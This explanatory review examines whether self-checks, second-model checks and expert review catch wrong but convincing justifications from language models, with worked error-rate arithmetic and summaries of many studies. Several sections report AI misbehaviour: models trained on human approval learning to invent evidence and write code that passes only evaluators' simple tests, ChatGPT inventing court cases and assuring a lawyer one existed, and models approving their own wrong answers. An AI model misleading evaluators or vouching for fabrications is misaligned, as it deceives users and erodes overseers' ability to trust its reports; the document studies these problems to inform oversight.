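# Checking language model answers by a second pass or expert review: does it stop wrong but convincing justifications?

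## What counts as a wrong but convincing justification, and what a check can do about it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers. Those reasons are the model's *justification*, whether they come before or after the answer. Reasoning models also write a longer working text, the *reasoning trace*, before the final answer, and any reasons in it count as justification too. Some answers are wrong, and their justifications can still persuade readers.

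Two safeguards against this are common. In a *checking step*, a model or a person (the *checker*) reviews the finished answer and accepts, rejects or revises it. If the model that answered is also the checker, the step is a *self-check*. In *expert review*, a qualified person reads the output and may edit or stop it before someone else relies on it.

In an invented example, one bolt in 200 from a factory is cracked. A scanner flags every cracked bolt and 4% of the sound ones. It flags a bolt, and the manager asks a model how likely the bolt is to be cracked. The model answers 96%. Its justification is that the scanner never misses a crack and raises a false alarm only 4% of the time, so a flagged bolt has a 4% chance of being sound and a 96% chance of being cracked.

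The right answer is about 11%. Out of 200 bolts, the scanner flags the one cracked bolt and about eight of the 199 sound ones, so roughly one flagged bolt in nine is cracked. Halfway through, the justification wrongly switches from 4% of the *sound* bolts to 4% of the *flagged* bolts, which is easy to miss.

The answer is not *correct*, and the justification is not *sound*, since soundness requires true premises and steps that follow from one another. The justification may well be *convincing*, meaning that a reader comes away believing the answer. Nobody can tell from the text whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually led the model to 96%. Perhaps the model made the mistake it wrote down. Or perhaps the manager had added "I'd guess 96%" to the question, and the model adopted that guess and then produced an argument for it.

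People most often confuse a convincing justification with a faithful one, which matches how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two properties and notes that either can occur without the other. It gives the example of a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations, writes a text to go with it. The training pushes the text towards what people find plausible but doesn't guarantee that it matches how the decision was made. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),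 these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. A checker who reads a justification can therefore judge whether it is sound, but mostly not whether it is faithful.

A sound argument guarantees a correct answer, so the justification for a wrong answer always contains a flaw, but a correct answer can also have a flawed justification. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three leading models solve 79 hard physics questions, producing 237 written solutions. Of these, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. Most of the 24 errors had little effect because the model corrected them later, they were in a side remark, or the answer was still right despite an arithmetic slip. In two cases, faulty reasoning led to the correct answer by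 luck. In one of these, a model was asked which way a resonance frequency of a violin moves when the player fits a mute, and it answered "down" because the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass.

The same work shows that arguments are harder to judge than answers. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step went wrong first. Unless otherwise noted, the error rates below therefore count wrong answers, which people can check against an answer key.

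### The path from model to reader

In the fullest arrangement, the model produces an answer, a checker goes over it, an expert reviews it, an interface displays it, and a reader decides what to do. Many systems leave out the checker, the expert, or both.

A checker who meets the 96% has four options:

- accept it, and it goes on unchanged;
- reject it, and the system withholds the answer or asks the model for another;
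- revise it, to 11% if all goes well, though a bad revision can also replace one wrong number with another, or spoil an answer that was right;
- annotate it, leaving the answer alone but attaching a remark, for instance that the two percentages have different bases.

An expert reviewer has the same options and usually more authority. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets out a legal version of this role, in which the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. For some biometric identification systems, it also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

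The display's designers choose whether to show the reader the answer alone or with its justification, and whether to add the checker's verdict or a list of sources. The reader then accepts the answer, rejects it or looks further.

When answers go through several checks, each person or model sees only what the earlier ones let through. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from such an arrangement, in which a model discards candidate solutions to scientific problems and experts with little time review the rest. Valid solutions are rare there, so the paper's first requirement is that the model discard very few of them. Within that limit, the model should remove as many bad ones as it can. A hospital that wants to keep wrong advice from patients might reasonably reverse these priorities.

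### False acceptance and false rejection

Either choice trades one kind of mistake against another. The *false acceptance rate* (FA) is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves, and the *false rejection rate* (FR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses the same abbreviations, while other papers call these the false positive and false negative rates, with acceptance as the "positive" verdict.

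A checker's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate, and vice versa. Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions without an answer key. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed under 3% of the flawed solutions, but it also flagged 92% of the correct ones. Fable 5 was a much better checker, missing 27% of the flawed solutions but flagging only 4% of the correct ones.

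What a reader downstream needs is a different figure again: of the answers that get through, how many are wrong? Let *e* be the share of wrong answers before the check. Then the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepts is

**e·FA / (e·FA + (1 − e)·(1 − FR))**

The numerator counts the wrong answers the checker accepts, and the denominator counts all the answers it accepts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a checker accepts 70% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones.

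| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 accepted answers 140 are wrong, or 15.6%. Before the check it was 20%. So a checker that gives the right verdict on 820 answers out of 1,000 has taken the reader from one error in five to a bit less than one in six. (A rubber stamp that approved everything would have been right on 800.)

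The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only if the checker accepts wrong answers less often than right ones. How far it falls depends on the ratio of those two acceptance rates, here 0.70 to 0.95. Eliminating false rejections would lower the share only from 15.6% to 14.9%, while cutting false acceptance from 70% to 20% would lower it to 5%.

Measured false acceptance rates can reach 70%. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models checked their own answers to questions about medical images and approved 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. These were fairly small open models answering a difficult kind of question, so the result doesn't show that such a rate is typical.

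Of the 100 rejected answers, 40 were right. If the system withholds all 100, users avoid 60 wrong answers but lose 40 right ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the system instead asks the model again until the checker accepts an answer, the accuracy of the final answers approaches that of the accepted answers. The paper calls the difference between this accuracy and the model's original accuracy the "verifier gain". In the example, it is 84.4% minus 80%, or 4.4 percentage points, a limit the system approaches only after many attempts.

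### When the reader goes along with it

*Overreliance* occurs when a reader accepts a wrong answer from a model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the word refers to an action. Trust is a state of mind, and people can rely on a system without trusting it because it saves them time or effort. The opposite failure, *underreliance*, is turning down good help.

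The simplest way to measure how much people rely on a model is to count how often they agree with it, but this includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore collect people's own answers first and count how often they switch to the model's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even this is difficult with long written answers, since a reader may adopt the argument but not the conclusion, or the reverse.

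*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The idea predates language models; the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces it to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, which discusses hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two errors. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow its bad advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

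Automation bias can cause overreliance, but it isn't the only cause. A manager who works through the bolt argument line by line and still misses the slip has overrelied without being especially deferential to machines. If the manager skips the argument because a checker approved it, that is close to an omission error. A safeguard that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the other.

### The selection problem

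A check changes how many errors reach the reader and may also change which ones. The following argument uses invented numbers and is not an experimental finding.

Suppose that half of the 200 wrong answers in the earlier example have a convincing justification and half a clumsy one, and that the checker accepts 90% of the convincing errors and 50% of the clumsy ones. It accepts 140 in all, so its false acceptance rate is still 70%, but the share of errors that are convincing rises from half before the check to 64% (90 of 140) after it. A reader who would accept 80% of the convincing errors and 40% of the clumsy ones accepts 120 wrong answers without the check and 92 with it. The check removes 30% of the errors, but the number the reader accepts falls by only 23%. If the checker accepted 70% of both kinds, the reader would accept 84, which is 30% fewer than without the check.

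If the same features of an answer sway both the checker and the reader, the errors that pass the check will disproportionately be the convincing ones. How much do the features that sway them overlap?

Plausible text does sway checkers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only whether an explanation was included. With an ordinary explanation, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers on average, down from 42.4% without one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations therefore made the models more likely to accept answers overall, but not clearly better at telling right from wrong. If one answer in five is wrong, the formula with these averages gives a small rise in the share of errors among accepted answers, from 15.8%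 to 16.7%, while the number of accepted errors rises from 115 to 141 per 1,000 answers. Heavier rhetoric made no difference. The effect seemed to depend on support specific to the answer, because generic filler had no such effect and an explanation borrowed from another question made the models more likely to reject answers.

It is less certain that people and models fall for the *same* texts. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations of moral judgements and showed them to 800 people. The readers noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where a needed step was missing. Models given the same task also did much worse on omissions, a shared weakness of the kind the argument depends on. However, Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found less overlap when they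 asked eight models to predict which replies in an online debating forum had changed the original poster's mind. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, but overall agreement between them was slight (0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the humans. Forum opinions differ from factual answers, but the result suggests that selection may have a stronger effect when one model checks another than when a person does the final check.

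### Two questions for the evidence

Researchers can test whether the check removes errors by comparing the checker's verdicts with a known answer key, without involving any readers. To test whether readers end up accepting fewer errors, they need human participants, including a comparison group who saw the same answers without the check.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. This is the formula from above applied to the reader instead of the checker, and it has the same weakness, since a reader who rejects nearly everything can score well. The number of wrong answers accepted should therefore be reported with it.

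A good result on the first question does not settle the second, because wrong explanations persuade readers and a visible check can raise their trust. In the invented example, the reader accepts 92 of the 140 errors that survive the check (66%). If the word "checked" beside each answer raised that share to 86%, the reader would accept 120 wrong answers, as many as with no check.

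## How wrong answers come to have convincing justifications

Suppose the factory manager replies to the 96% with "Why?" The model runs again on the whole conversation, including the 96%, and writes the text most likely to come next. That text is usually an argument for the number already given. If the first answer had been 11%, the same question would have produced an argument for 11%.

This is *after-the-fact justification*. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such a justification cannot be faithful if the model, in its second run, has no access to the internal activity that produced the answer. Sarkar thinks the same holds when the user requests the answer and the explanation in one message. Reasons given before the answer differ somewhat because the answer builds on them, but a hint like the manager's "I'd guess 96%" can steer both the reasons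 and the answer.

In an example from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), the justification for an answer changed with the confidence the prompt requested. The question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When a second prompt told it to sound sure, it explained that carts that stick together share a final velocity. When the prompt told it to sound unsure of the same answer, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", although two carts stuck together must move in the same direction.

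### Models instructed to defend a wrong answer

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, all long outdated, defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. For each question, they picked a wrong option that was only slightly worse than the right one and told the model to convince an audience that the wrong option was definitely correct. Crowd workers scored how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

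The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three rises were statistically significant, but the last two are tiny. The starting scores are also odd. They should hardly depend on which model would later do the explaining, yet they differ by up to 0.78, more than any of the rises. The explanations did move people towards wrong answers, but it is hard to say how far. (Of three models that scored the same material, two also moved towards the wrong answers and one did not.)

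Ajwani and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo search the explanations for ten persuasion strategies. On the commonsense questions, 79 to 90% of explanations emphasised the wrong option's advantages over the others, and 67 to 79% selected evidence in its favour. In a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of explanations reframed the question. In one item, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4, which had to argue for "neutral", wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence is a complete summary instead of whether it follows from the first.

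The analysis covered only defences of wrong answers, but Ajwani and colleagues expect models to use the same strategies when defending right ones. A reader who spots one of these strategies may therefore learn little about whether the answer is wrong.

### What the reasons add for the reader

A wrong answer can also persuade without any reasons. To separate the effect of the answer from the effect of its explanation, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared participants who saw only a verdict with participants who also saw an explanation. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing the AI feedback. The researchers had GPT-3 write the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because"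 or "This is FALSE because", depending on which verdict they wanted, and kept only the better ones.

A bare wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. So the explanations made things worse, but the verdict alone did most of the damage. (The trivia set is less reliable. It counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that it is bright orange, which is the actual colour.)

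Deceptive explanations also shifted people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison, suspect that novelty and emotional content played a part. A simpler possible reason is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to shift their ratings when the feedback agrees with them.

Longer explanations have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues varied how long explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right from wrong. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, readers were more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with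 no reasons. Guessing would give 50%.

The explanations left out some of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. Readers given ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60% on the same measure, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 75 to 78%. Readers judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched those probabilities, with "I am not sure" on the doubtful ones. But their own answers to the questions became no more accurate, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

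### Training on human approval

In the experiments by Ajwani and Danry, the models wrote misleading text because researchers asked for it. Ordinary training could in principle lead models to do this without being asked. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve convincing wrong answers, the training rewards those as well.

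*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer and argument about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers trained one version of the reading model on ratings of arguments for this task and another on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people tend to check programs with simple tests.

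| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators thought of. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

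As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward only for answers that were actually correct. These models did become more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. In the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "not sure".

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the machine-learning conference ICLR, casts doubt on the cause of these results. It reports that the original paper's code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, but it has little chance to learn to answer correctly. Wen's group replied that limited information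 was part of the design, though the paper does not mention it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings with whole stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model may also have been part of the problem. They did not repeat the human study. Wen's evaluators had the full passage, and they approved more wrong answers after training. It is still unclear whether a normally built training process would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that it could, but think the reported effect is inflated.

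Broader evidence on newer models comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They measure whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which is not the same as how well a model can defend any answer it is given. One rater sees only the answer, and another sees the answer with its justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first rater judged it correctly. They then average the second rater's accuracy over the groups:

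**v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)**

Right answers are labeled TP if the first rater accepted them and FN if the first rater rejected them. Wrong answers are labeled TN if rejected and FP if accepted. A second rater who approves everything scores 1 on TP and FN and 0 on TN and FP. The average is 0.5, the same as guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training. For one of them, on school arithmetic, raters who saw the justification caught 71.7% of the errors in the FP group before the model was trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and 60.2% afterwards. This drop fits the concern about training on human approval, although a better model's remaining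 mistakes may be subtler. The raters were themselves models, and their agreement with 19 students on competition maths was only moderate (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw the model's answer either alone or with one of three additions: the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the model's probabilities for all the options.

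| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the model's own 60%. Of their 24-point lead over students who saw the answer alone, 16 points came from questions the model had right and 8 from questions it had wrong. The explanations therefore helped students more in accepting right answers than in correcting wrong ones. These students still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors, though some may have rejected the model's answer and then picked another wrong one. The test also included only four wrong answers from the model, so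 a few explanations that made the error unusually easy to see could have had a large effect on the result.

The same team's experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, gave a different result. Among 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%). In a second group of 100 students, those given written explanations corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, the lowest share of any group with AI help, though the differences between those groups could have been due to chance.

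Explanations can also help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without an explanation to 63.4% with one, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Model judges making the same kind of prediction gained considerably more.

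People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation stated a rule or fact that also settled the follow-up question. Such an explanation is useful even if the model has no insight into its own workings, since the model may well rely on the same rule or fact again. Other explanations misled people. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer.

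### How easily readers can check the reasons

One explanation for these mixed results is that reasons help readers who can check them and mostly persuade those who cannot. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, whereas most of Steyvers's participants lacked the knowledge to test the arguments they read. The manager can find the error in the bolt argument with pencil and paper, but could not have detected an invented test report from the scanner's manufacturer that way if the justification had cited one.

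Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. For three small models, justifications of maths answers scored 0.73 to 0.78, and those of factual answers 0.63 to 0.69. When a model rewrote the maths justifications to show where other attempts at the same problem disagreed, the scores rose for all three. The same rewriting did not reliably raise the scores for factual questions, which rose consistently only after a stronger model had checked each claim. Danry and colleagues found that explanations for false headlines persuaded people less when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, a flaw readers can spot without knowing anything about the news story.

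Wen's evaluators, however, had the passage in front of them or could run the program, and they still approved many wrong answers. Lack of time was probably part of the reason. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, and they had three minutes.

Justifications do not always help, even when readers can check them. The students in Zhu's study judged 83.6% of the maths answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. They could evidently work out much of the maths themselves, so the justifications added little. Justifications may be most useful when readers can follow the argument but would not have found it alone. This could be true of the LSAT students, who got fewer than half the questions right when they saw only the model's answer.

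The result for the expert explanations is harder to account for. Students did much better with the model's explanations than with the experts', although both explained the same LSAT questions in words. Students also rated the model's explanations as clearer, 4.40 against 3.70 out of 5, so good writing may matter as much as the type of question. Cohen and colleagues note that their logic and visual experiments also differed in the model and the quality of the explanations, so the experiments cannot isolate one cause. A direct test would give readers the same wrong answers with equally well-written justifications that differ only in how long they take to check.

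## Asking the same model to check its own answer

When Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, it argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to counter this, and ChatGPT invented several. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of named judges and a legal argument. When Schwartz asked "Is Varghese a real case", ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on two legal databases.

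In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, on the colleague who had signed the filing, and on their firm. Six of the cases they had cited did not exist.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's assurance misled anyone. Schwartz first suggested that he had asked the question before filing, but later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory", and noted that Schwartz had looked for the case himself and not found it. Either way, ChatGPT confirmed an invented case when asked to check it. Looking in the cited volume would have exposed the error, because the citation belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

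### Answer, verdict, revision

Schwartz only asked for a verdict. Researchers usually test a longer procedure, in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then writes a final answer using the review. If the review takes place in the same conversation (a *continued context*), the model's input includes its first answer and the reasons it gave. In a *fresh context*, the model reviews the answer in a new conversation that contains only the question and that answer. This removes the earlier reasoning, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

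A second look can help because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell the true statement from a false one before they could supply the fact themselves. When training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to supply the fact before they lost the ability to recognise it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real data, such as old basketball scores.

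These tests used false statements that the researchers had chosen. A model's own mistake is harder to catch, because the model produced it as a likely answer and may well rate it as likely again. A model can also approve two conflicting answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but approved both the new answer and the old one when checking.

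### The arithmetic of repeated revision

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let *K* be the chance that a right answer stays right, and *C* the chance that a wrong one is corrected. Then

**next accuracy = a·K + (1 − a)·C**

The checker in the first section's example accepted 95% of 800 right answers and 70% of 200 wrong ones. Suppose the checker is the model itself, and it revises every answer it rejects. It rejects 40 right answers and, in the worst case, replaces them all with wrong ones, so *K* is 0.95. It also rejects 60 wrong answers and corrects half of them, so *C* is 0.15. The model ends up with 760 + 30 = 790 right answers, ten fewer than before.

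Another round brings the number down to about 782. If *K* and *C* stay the same, accuracy approaches

**C / (1 − K + C)**

which here is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. At that point each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. A model that started at 60% would improve, to 63% after one round, and approach the same 75% from below.

As described in the first section, withholding the answers this checker rejected raised accuracy among the rest from 80% to 84.4%. A check can therefore be good enough to decide which answers to withhold and still do harm when it triggers revisions.

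More accurate models also need better checks. Revision helps only if *C* / (1 − *K*) is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). A model that is right 80% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, the first rate must be more than 19 times the second.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula, with CL for *K* and CS for *C*. They estimated both values from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Across eight models and eight sets of tasks, the predictions closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the models still reached the same final accuracy, as the formula implies.

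Yang and colleagues call this final value an upper bound, but it is one only for models that start below it. They also treat *K* and *C* as constant. This assumption held well enough in their tests, where each round asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. It could fail if a model corrects its easy errors first and the remaining ones are harder to correct.

### The early failures

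Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision made several models of the time perform worse. They used the three-step procedure on questions that included school arithmetic and commonsense. In a separate test, they used an answer key to decide when the system should stop revising.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With answer key |
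|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier papers had reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from changing right answers, so *K* was 1 and accuracy could not fall. But anyone who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right arithmetic answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

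Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed part of the failure to the prompt. The 2023 prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer and then improve it, which implies that the answer is wrong. In one example, the model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and chose "field". On review, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When the prompt neutrally asked it to verify the answer, it kept "field".

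The reply also recommends setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. With neutral wording and zero temperature, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 75.9% to 76.0–76.5%, depending on whether the review was meant to give its verdict or its reasons first. Better instructions therefore prevented the drop to 38%, but revision still barely improved accuracy.

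Wording and temperature do not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran two of their models at zero temperature and told them that the answer might be correct or incorrect, but both still did worse on arithmetic after one round of checking. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points, though that is only seven questions out of 200, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5%.

### Newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated this kind of test with five newer models. Revision raised the scores pooled across models on every set of questions, but the size of the gain varied greatly. *K*, *C* and the limit for each case can be calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

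| Questions | Model | Accuracy, before → after | K | C | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% → 85.1% | 97% | 25% | 88% |
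| Expert exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 23% | 12% | 14% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37% |

In the logic puzzles, the model had to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They can be very hard to find, but anyone can check them by going through the conditions one by one. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made almost no right answers wrong. In the table, only the changes on the puzzles are statistically significant.

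The exam questions have no such shortcut. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 out of every 100 right. After revision, only 2.5 of those 11 were still right, while 11 others had become right. *K* was therefore not far above *C*, so the second answer depended little on whether the first had been right.

Stronger models may not be better at correcting themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. Stav and colleagues' results fit this only on hard reasoning questions without answer options, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected 9% of its errors and the other four models corrected 14 to 24%. The pattern did not appear on multiple-choice questions.

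Some apparent corrections come from how the answers are graded. In these tests, a program usually looks for the final answer in the model's text. If a long solution reaches the length limit before stating its answer, the program marks it wrong. If a shorter revision then states the correct answer, the program marks it right, even though the first solution might have reached the same answer with more room.

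Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the effect of unreadable answers from that of real changes of answer in 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 combinations where unreadable answers were common, they affected accuracy more than real changes did, and could make revision look helpful or harmful depending on the prompt. In a smaller test with two much larger models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but changes between readable answers produced no net gain. Unreadable answers could also explain some of the gains in the table above.

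Chen and colleagues also found that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rarely changed a readable answer on review. Only the smallest models changed their answers often, and frequently for the worse. A model that nearly always keeps its answer has a *K* near 1 and a *C* near 0, so revision does little harm but leaves almost every error in place.

### Approving one's own errors

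In an audit of medical image questions by Jin and colleagues, six models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The models could have been lenient towards nearly any answer, so each one also judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's mistakes were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had made the error itself. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

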